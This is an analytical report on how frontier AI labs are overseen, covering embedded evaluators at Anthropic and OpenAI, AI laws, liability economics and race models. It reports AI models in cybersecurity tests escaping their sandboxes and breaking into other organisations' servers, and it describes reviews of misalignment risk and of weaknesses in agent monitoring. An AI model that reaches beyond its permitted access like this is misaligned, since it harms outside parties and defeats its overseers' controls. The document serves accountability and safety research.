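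OpenAI's history shows how hard it can be for a board to restrain a laboratory. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The dispute was an imperfect test of safety oversight, because the board gave little explanation and may have handled the matter badly. But investors, a large business partner and employees with valuable shares all wanted the company to carry on, and any board that tried to halt a profitable model would face opposition from the same groups.

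### METR at Anthropic

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own models, so outside evaluators can do little without their cooperation. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

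In May METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the danger that a model would automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low, but it based this conclusion on other evidence, such as its own tests. It thought Anthropic's argument was inadequate because the company had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. The survey had too few respondents and its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

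A review in October came to a similarly mixed conclusion about another danger, misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's July models was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent it. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

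If the model is safe because its abilities are limited, that verdict won't carry over to more capable models. Each will need a new argument, and the review gives reasons to doubt that Anthropic's methods could supply one. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It did neither, although METR made minor wording changes after hearing the company's comments. A company that wanted only praise would have used the veto, but readers had to rely on Anthropic choosing not to.

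In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. It argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, so outsiders should see the evidence and publish their reasoned conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff received equipment, workspace and roughly the access that Anthropic's risk assessment teams have. Anthropic gave up its veto over their findings, but it can still require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them.

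The first results appeared on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An outside reviewer can check the company's assessment in this way, but under the framework the company still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and what to do next.

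METR's companion assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was accelerating research at the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and which of its conclusions depended on them. Anthropic's reason is credible, since knowledge of how to speed up AI research is itself dangerous. Still, the public must now rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

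How much better that is depends on METR's independence. Anthropic compares the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly misleading. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for company auditors would disqualify many of METR's staff, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted.

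METR's conduct partly answers the first objection, because reviewers who wanted to please their friends would hardly have called the central evidence inadequate. The last objection is harder to answer. Bank examiners work for a government that can restrict what the bank does, and the bank cannot send them away. METR's staff need the laboratory's permission to be there, though they can tell the public what they have seen. Such disclosures can have real effects. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that METR's November findings prompted calls to regulate AI systems that build their successors. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to propose by mid-December 2026 ways for governments to fund such evaluators, secure their access and protect their independence.

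### OpenAI's assessors and its three dismissals

In September 2026 Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. On November 16 the company named its first four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate agreement with a defined scope.

Two of the assessors have published details. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six Apollo staff will study whether models try to undermine the training and controls that OpenAI applies to them. Apollo may publicly describe the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, beginning in December, to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception. Transluce is taking no payment. OpenAI must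 approve the participating staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will publicly report which requests OpenAI refused.

Transluce writes that this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. It is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because a company is custodian of a model from the day it is trained, and the public has no other way to learn about a model the company has not released. The board's Safety and Security Committee, however, will receive the full, unredacted report. The arrangement therefore gives the committee, which could delay a release, more information than it gives anyone who could criticise the committee for not doing so.

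Critics told NPR that the program fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that no assessor could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, they must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

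Access to a laboratory's systems can help outside evaluators find weaknesses in them. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

Access to employees matters more because OpenAI has fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, as it confirmed on October 9. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said its investigation found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

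The researchers rejected this. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a July incident in which its agents broke into another company's servers. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to the company's safety oversight groups, the three also warned that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

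Outsiders cannot yet tell who is right. A company that guards model weights and security flaws must be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, and if the three researchers did so, OpenAI's action could count as careful custody. But inspectors learn much of what matters from what employees volunteer. Staff who hear Korbak's account without knowing what he is accused of will probably tell METR less, whatever OpenAI intended. The company could reduce the damage by stating exactly which rule it believes the researchers broke and what employees may safely tell an evaluator.

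Universities give a tenured professor far better protection in a comparable dispute, but they give much less to a doctoral student, who may need that professor's recommendation for years.

### What the AI laws cover

Three laws now place duties on developers of powerful AI models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), and New York's RAISE Act. All three identify the models that need the most scrutiny by the amount of computation used to train them.

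| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the strictest duties | More than 10²⁵ operations, and regulators can add other models | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Research | Exempts models built solely for scientific research, and most development work before release | Covers risks from a developer's internal use of its models | Exempts accredited universities doing academic research |
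| Small developers | No exemption for size, but simpler ways to comply | Most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Strongest sanction | Regulators can restrict or recall a model on the market | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
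| Status in December 2026 | In force for general-purpose models since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

California's law requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. They must also report serious incidents to the state and give the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A company that breaks its framework can be fined, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

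The law also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks from retaliation when they report a serious danger to the authorities, or to someone inside the company with the power to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR among those who can receive protected reports. Legislators wrote the law before companies had evaluators working in their offices, and a simple amendment could add them.

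The European law comes closest to a power to stop work, because regulators can have a model withdrawn from sale, but a model that stays inside the laboratory mostly falls under the research exemption. A developer must still notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computation threshold, which can happen before training ends. California can also learn about unreleased models but cannot halt them. None of the three laws lets an official enter a company and suspend a training run, whereas the select agent program lets officials suspend work with anthrax at a university or a company.

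University researchers fall outside almost all of these rules, partly because of explicit exemptions and partly because they cannot afford enough computation to be covered. That is reasonable for most academic work, since rules written for OpenAI would overwhelm a group of five. But when an academic laboratory deliberately trains a small model to misbehave, none of the three laws requires anyone to check how the laboratory contains it.

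The computation thresholds could also stop covering some companies that develop highly capable models. The thresholds identify the most capable models only while ability depends mainly on computation, and better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less.

If algorithms improve enough, some of the world's most capable models may not legally count as frontier models in California and New York, because training them would take fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A company that had trained even one model above that threshold would remain a frontier developer, but its duties before releasing a particular model depend on how much computation went into training that model. A rival with equally capable models that had never crossed the threshold would have far fewer legal duties, as would a small company or university that could now afford to train such a model.

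Europe is better placed, because its threshold is ten times lower and its regulators can designate a model as dangerous for other reasons, such as its abilities or number of users. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. Lowering the threshold would be the easiest change, but each reduction would cover more harmless models and more developers without a legal department.

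Regulating models by tests of what they can do, rather than by the amount of computation used to train them, would match the danger more closely. But a developer can estimate the computation before training starts, so a regulator can ask questions before the model exists, whereas tests are possible only once the laboratory has the model.

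## Who is harmed by an accident and who pays for it

Accidents cost a laboratory money, so it has a reason to be careful even without laws and inspectors. A company that pays for its chemists' injuries, for example, has a reason to prevent them, but much less reason to prevent damage that someone else would pay for. Harm to people outside the institution that caused it is called external harm, and the institution may not have to pay for it.

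Most accidents in chemistry laboratories hurt the people in the room. The accidents people fear most from AI, such as a model helping someone release a pathogen, would mostly hurt people outside the laboratory. Company chemistry laboratories may have earned their good reputation for safety because accidents hurt their own workers, an incentive that largely disappears when a company holds a frontier model.

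### The price of a death and the price of a disaster

California fined UCLA $31,875 over Sheri Sangji's death, but *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) puts the full cost to the University of California at more than $24.5 million. The university spent about $4.5 million defending Patrick Harran against the criminal charges and over $20 million on safety improvements across its campuses. Sangji's sister Naveen noted that the legal fees alone could have bought about 86,000 laboratory coats.

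Suppose a chemical company would lose $24.5 million if a worker died, and that $50,000 of training and protective clothing would cut the chance of a death by one percentage point. The company can expect to save 1% of $24.5 million, or $245,000. That is almost five times what it spends, so it would buy the training and clothing even if it had no concern for the worker.

Now suppose the company also holds something that could do $10 billion of damage to the public, and that spending $10 million would cut the chance of this by one percentage point. To the public, the precaution is worth $100 million, ten times its cost. But the company has only $500 million in assets, so a disaster would bankrupt it and leave most of the victims' losses unpaid. The precaution would save the company an expected 1% of $500 million, or $5 million, so it doesn't spend the $10 million.

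In general, a custodian that looks only at its own money will buy a precaution when

cost < (cut in probability) × (the harm or the custodian's assets, whichever is smaller).

| Who decides, and about what | Cost of precaution | Harm | Most the decider can lose | Expected saving | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, a worker's death | $50,000 | $24.5 million | $24.5 million | $245,000 | Yes |
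| Company, a public disaster | $10 million | $10 billion | $500 million | $5 million | No |
| University, a public disaster | $10 million | $10 billion | $500 million | $5 million | No |
| The public, a public disaster | $10 million | $10 billion | $10 billion | $100 million | Yes |

A university that could pay $500 million faces the same calculation as the company, so moving the dangerous object to a campus does not help. Some universities would pay far less. Texas law generally caps the injury liability of a state body such as Texas Tech at $500,000 per event, and at that cap the expected saving is $5,000.

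The example overstates how reliably the company would protect its workers. The $20 million that the University of California spent on safety bought something useful, so it is debatable whether to count it as a loss. If we count only the legal defense, the expected saving falls to $45,000 and the company would refuse to spend $50,000. If we count only the fine, the saving falls to $319. Even harm inside the laboratory therefore costs an employer little unless prosecutors or courts make it expensive. The fine was also a small part of the cost after Thea Ekins-Coward lost her arm in an accident in Hawaii in 2016. It was reduced from $115,500 to $69,300, but the university settled with her for $6.7 million in 2024.

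The largest AI companies could pay far more than $500 million, but the harms could also be far larger. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and argues that no AI company could cover a catastrophe of that kind. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court would award. Cutting the risk of a $16 trillion disaster by one percentage point is worth $160 billion to the public but only $1 billion to a company that could pay at most $100 billion.

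A company's owners do have more at stake than its present assets, because they also lose its future profits if it goes bankrupt. Its managers may also care about strangers for their own sake. But public safety then depends on how much of the owners' money the managers are willing to give up, which is a weaker protection than the chemist has.

### Low injury rates at Texas City

A company can also fail to prevent a disaster that it would have to pay for. Safety engineers distinguish personal safety (preventing common injuries such as falls and cuts) from process safety (preventing rare large releases, fires and explosions). The best-known example of the difference is BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas.

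On March 23, 2005, operators there were restarting a unit after maintenance. They overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid while a faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid poured into a vent stack and erupted from its open top, and the vapor caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. All the dead were contractors working in or near trailers close to the unit. The blast also damaged houses up to three-quarters of a mile away.

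In 2004 the refinery had reported the lowest injury rate in its history, about a third of the industry average, even though three workers died there that year. The Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, counted 23 deaths at the site over the previous 30 years. It also found at least eight earlier releases of flammable vapor from vent stacks of this kind. BP called for budget cuts of 25 percent in 1999 and again for 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair.

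On the Board's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe from major accidents. Injury rates are a poor measure of that risk, because a refinery can halve the number of falls and cuts among its workers without anyone checking whether a tower can overflow.

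The explosion cost BP more than $1.5 billion, which it could afford, so a shortage of assets does not explain its carelessness. Executives could see the savings from deferred maintenance in every year's budget, but nothing they watched as closely showed the growing danger. The worked example assumes that managers know how much a precaution reduces the risk, but the number managers watched at Texas City could not be used to work that out.

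This weakens the chemical industry's good record as evidence about AI. Dow's injury rate, Canada's exposure reports and the surveys of who wears a lab coat all measure personal safety, and Texas City would have scored well on injury rate. AI companies have similar measures, such as how often a model answers a harmful request. A fall in that rate is encouraging about ordinary misuse, but it is little evidence of whether a model might one day cause a catastrophe.

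### When the harm leaves the site

Companies have also released pathogens. In July and August 2019, a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, in northwestern China, used expired disinfectant while making an animal vaccine against brucellosis. Live bacteria escaped in its waste gas, and the wind carried them to a veterinary research institute, where doctors began finding infections among students and staff that November. By September 2020 the city had confirmed 3,245 infections, and later counts were higher. Officials said the state-controlled company that owned the factory would begin paying compensation that October, more than a year after the leak.

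On September 2, 2014, staff at a vaccine plant in Rixensart, Belgium, owned by the drug company GSK, accidentally released 45 liters of concentrated live poliovirus solution into the sewer. The liquid went through a treatment plant and into a river. Nobody is known to have caught polio, partly because the virus was diluted and most Belgians were vaccinated, which the public had paid for rather than GSK. In a roughly similar way, outsiders can limit the damage from an AI model that is good at breaking into computers by repairing their software before anyone misuses the model, but they have to pay for the repairs themselves.

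Universities can cause this kind of harm too. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox. The university's medical school kept the virus in a laboratory one floor below her workplace. The small scale of university work protects neighbors from a chemical explosion, but it protects them much less from a pathogen, which can multiply. AI models fall somewhere between chemicals and pathogens, because a university that could never train a frontier model might still hold a copy that could be stolen.

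### The race between companies

The worked example leaves out competition, which can make companies reckless even about harms that would fall on them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a catastrophe but slows the company down. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three researchers work, the model assumes that companies believe being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe would hurt all of them, whoever caused it.

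When more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe rises. With enough companies, they keep racing even though the winner can expect to lose more than it gains from reaching AGI. Dziuda explained that since a catastrophe would harm them whether or not they took part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

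This can be rational, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose three equally matched companies are racing for a prize worth 100, there is a 30% chance that the winner's AGI causes a catastrophe, and a catastrophe costs every company 300. The winner can expect 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20, which is worse than the 0 it would get if nobody raced. A company that drops out while the others carry on can expect −90. A company that stays in has a one-in-three chance of winning, so it can expect 70/3 − 90, or about −67. Each company is therefore better off racing, even though all three would be better off if nobody did.

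*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a scenario with three companies and separates the prize for winning from the shared danger. In this scenario, making a company pay for its own disasters would not stop it from racing, because it already suffers from everyone's disasters. This needs a different remedy from the problem of companies having too few assets to pay for the damage. Removing the contest for the prize closed most of the gap between how the companies behave when racing and when cooperating. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, or 25% in a milder version, and neither figure is an estimate.

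The effect of the number of companies is less certain. In an earlier model, *Competitively Irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025), the danger appears once there are two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. Adding competitors has the opposite effect in the later model, which Polborn co-wrote, so the difference comes from how the race is modelled rather than from a dispute between rival researchers. Competition creates the danger in both models, but because they differ on the effect of adding competitors, a government should be slower to conclude that merging AI companies would make them safer.

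Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily. In their model, each company can set its speed anywhere from zero to one at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. Whenever the leading company's abilities are ahead of safety, both companies face some risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A company's profit grows with its own abilities at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a rate β, so profits grow at α − β when both race.

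If the companies keep level with safety research instead, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but they run no risk. Starting from that level, pacing together is at least as profitable as racing together only if

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β),

where λ is the effective hazard, a single constant rate that summarizes the rising danger from racing. Suppose racing makes profits grow by 20% a year and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Two purely selfish companies would rather race than pace themselves as long as the yearly risk of a disaster that destroyed them both was below roughly 10%.

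In a middle range of risk above that level, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium, depending on what each company expects of the other. Racing forever stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is higher still. *Racing to Ruin*, a related model, adds doubts about whether the rival is rational. If those doubts are strong enough, both companies race until the disaster happens.

Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own lost profits and point out that companies would find restraint easier if they also considered harm to society. They also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder, because a company can build a lead before its rival notices. This gives Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to have embedded evaluators besides catching dishonesty, since the evaluators could reassure rivals as well as the public.

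### Companies that ask to be bound

Anthropic has given much the same reasoning for changing its own rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's safety framework, published in 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed that commitment in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME such promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

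Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that this situation had not yet arisen.

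In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons: tests for dangerous abilities had proved too ambiguous to show clearly when a model crossed a line, the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules, and one company might be unable to achieve the strictest protections. According to a RAND report it cited, the highest level of security for model weights would probably require help from national security agencies.

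The new policy still promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have contained the risk, it will do so equally well before continuing. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, or when Anthropic cannot tell whether one is, and competitive pressure would be greatest in these cases.

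Critics saw a broken promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues base a less obvious criticism on a model in which rivals slow down when one company credibly commits to moving more carefully, because they have less to fear from it. If that is right, Anthropic gave up one of the few tools that might have slowed the others. Anthropic has some evidence that rivals follow its example, since it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. But adopting a framework is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and the delay to its next model, which Anthropic announced in November 2026, is too recent to show how rivals will respond.

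Employees have also asked for common rules. In July 2026 more than 1,100 people working at AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. Fudenberg and Koh put the number above 1,300 by late September. The signers' decision to ask the government, rather than only their own employers, suggests they doubted that any one employer would or could slow down alone.

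Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and powers to pace the whole frontier. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to get ahead.

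Anthropic's own delays give a rough idea of how much longer it would wait if its rivals had to wait too. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a wait of 14 days. It has also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, a delay reported in the headline of Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. So the company will accept some delay without its rivals, but its voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one it wants for everyone.

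Slowing down may harm customers less than the company, which would risk falling behind its competitors. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable and making them safer. Extra safety research must take computing power from one of the other two. In Gan's main scenario, when capability research and other internal uses take more than about 64% of the total, customers lose less if the computing power comes from capability research than if it comes from serving them. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers, so its customers would lose relatively little from a slowdown.

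### The charge of regulatory capture

Many people distrust these requests. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that only large, established companies can afford to follow. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's AI chief, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. In September, he had told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption to "form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

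Critics who want more regulation are also suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to reject regulation, but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that by December the proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

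A company may ask for common rules because it fears a race and wants its rivals bound, or because it wants to keep newcomers out. The content of the rules is better evidence of its motive than the request itself. A compulsory wait before a much stronger model helps build its successor would fall hardest on the companies with the strongest models, so it would be a poor way to protect a leader. Compulsory audits and resident evaluators would burden a small competitor more, unless the law exempted it or the government paid. A leading company would also gain if everyone had to stop while it was ahead.

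Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and the proposals, but this doesn't settle the question either. Shareholders may have expected the rules to protect the company, or may have thought the delay would cost the company little and help its reputation. The rise may also have had other causes, and one morning's trading is too little evidence to tell.

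Sacks's alternative is for the companies simply to agree to slow down. As *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* explains, however, agreements between competitors to restrict output are suspect under antitrust law, and a joint pause could look like one. Even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies from cooperating on safety. The government could remove that fear with narrow guidance on which safety agreements it will allow, without granting a general exemption or letting companies fix prices.

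### The pressures on academics

University researchers race too, even without shareholders, because scientists give most of the credit for a discovery to whoever publishes first. A professor who delays an experiment for a safety review may lose that credit to another group, just as a company may lose customers. The prize is much smaller than a share of the AI market, but race models depend on the size of the prize relative to what the racer has to lose, which matters for a young scientist because the prize can be a career.

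The tenure system makes this worse. New professors typically have about six years to earn a permanent post, mostly through publications and grants. In Scientific American's conversation with Chemjobber, Janet Stemwedel, a philosopher of science who trained as a chemist, argued that professors seeking tenure work out what the university actually rewards and spend their time on it. She thought the habit continued after tenure because their colleagues still judge work by the same standards. Harran already had tenure when Sangji died, so fear of losing his job can't explain why nobody checked her training.

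Grants are time-limited, so a group that stops to redesign a dangerous experiment spends part of its grant on salaries during the delay and has less to show when it applies for more money. The delay is worse for junior staff on short contracts. Six months is a quarter of a two-year postdoctoral contract, and a later employer may notice that someone has few publications without knowing the reason.

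People on short contracts also escape some of the consequences of their choices. Paul Hurley, whose syringe technique Sangji seems to have learned, had left UCLA by the time of the fire. Stemwedel suspected that permanent staff may decide, perhaps without realizing it, that teaching safe habits to people who will soon leave isn't worth much of their time. Both problems are smaller in a company where people expect to work together for ten years. But frontier AI companies are young and their researchers change employers often, so they may have less of this advantage than Dow.

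The person who makes the decisions is even further removed from the institution that pays at a university than at a company. Harran ran the laboratory, Sangji suffered the burns, and the University of California paid millions to defend Harran. The rule in the worked example assumes a single decision-maker with $500 million at stake. A professor deciding whether to retrain a model to deceive people has almost no money at stake, and a student has even less.

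Academics can abandon dangerous research more easily than companies can. A tenured professor who does so keeps a salary, and there is no share price to fall. This is partly why the Texas Tech project's partners could stop work for months. Academic races are also easier to calm. In 2018 the journal *PLOS Biology* began accepting papers from scientists whose rivals had published the same finding within the previous six months, which makes coming second much less of a setback. No such rule could make customers buy the second-best AI model. University research is therefore less likely to produce a race that endangers the public, but a university is no better prepared to pay for an accident.

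### Reputation, liability and insurance

Defenders of companies can reply that the market, as well as the courts, makes carelessness expensive. Sacks argues that product liability and the market already discipline AI companies, and he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Customers do punish carelessness. Phoenix Environmental Labs, a commercial laboratory in Connecticut, received fines of $907,253 in 2022, mostly for exposing workers to a toxic solvent. Buntz thinks the damage to its reputation may have been worse than the fines, because environmental testing clients usually require proof that a laboratory obeys the law.

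Reputation also works through hiring. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The account is self-serving but plausible, since a few hundred sought-after researchers can choose their employer. This pressure works best for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply. A ten-month pause is expensive, and it is not very attractive to researchers who hope to build new models.

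Customers and recruits can punish a company only for accidents they notice, and they do so most reliably when they are the victims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* distinguishes accidents that hurt a product's buyers from accidents that hurt everyone else. Buyers can take their business elsewhere, which adds market pressure to the pressure from the courts, but bystanders have no business to withdraw. A catastrophe would also damage the whole industry's reputation, so a careful company could suffer for a careless rival's mistake, and the careless company would bear only part of that damage.

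Constantin reports that from December 9, 2026, European law will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. An injured person will have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was negligent. This will make it easier to win a case against an AI developer but will not increase what the developer can pay. The precaution would therefore still save the company in the worked example only $5 million, and the company would refuse it.

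Insurance could close part of that gap. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster would have reason to inspect the company, charge it more for taking risks, or refuse to cover it. But insurance also gives companies less reason to be careful, because someone else will pay, and insurers have sometimes kept customers by charging too little or encouraging superficial compliance. The same article, whose author works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurance could make frontier companies safer, but probably only if governments require them to insure against catastrophes. Ordinary policies typically exclude such losses.

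Friedman proposes making the companies insure each other. If a disaster cost more than the responsible company could pay, the other frontier companies would have to cover the rest, with the riskier ones paying more. Suppose the worked example has five companies, each worth $500 million. A $10 million precaution that cuts the risk of the $10 billion disaster by one percentage point still saves the company holding the dangerous object only $5 million, but it now also saves the other four a total of $20 million. Because the five would save $25 million together, the other four would have good reason to insist on the precaution or help pay for it.

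The scheme would also give rivals a reason to watch each other, and they understand the technology better than most regulators. But companies that share the bill might agree to hide a problem instead of fixing it, and the five companies' combined $2.5 billion would still cover only a quarter of the damage. The assets of the whole industry might not cover a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, in which case the companies would again have too little reason to prevent it.

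## Incidents in AI research at companies and universities

Economic reasoning predicts that a company will take too little care to avoid harming outsiders. By the end of 2026, this prediction could be compared with real incidents, in which AI models under test at four companies and a British government institute had attacked other people's computer systems. Universities have a shorter record, of researchers deliberately experimenting on the public. This section covers only cases from research and testing, because harm from products in ordinary use is poor evidence of how well a laboratory guards its experiments.

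Most of the 2026 cases began with a "capture the flag" challenge, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Developers run these tests with the model's usual filters off, so safety depends mostly on the sandbox, an isolated set of machines from which the model should be unable to reach real systems.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how this disclosure led Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by July 24 had found three intrusions, the earliest from April. It contacted the three affected organisations and its testing contractor, Irregular,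 on July 27, and told the public on July 30. Neither of the two organisations it reached had noticed anything.

Anthropic told its model, Claude, that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Neither company knew until July. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the connections beforehand, or watching the tests as they ran, would have exposed the problem sooner.

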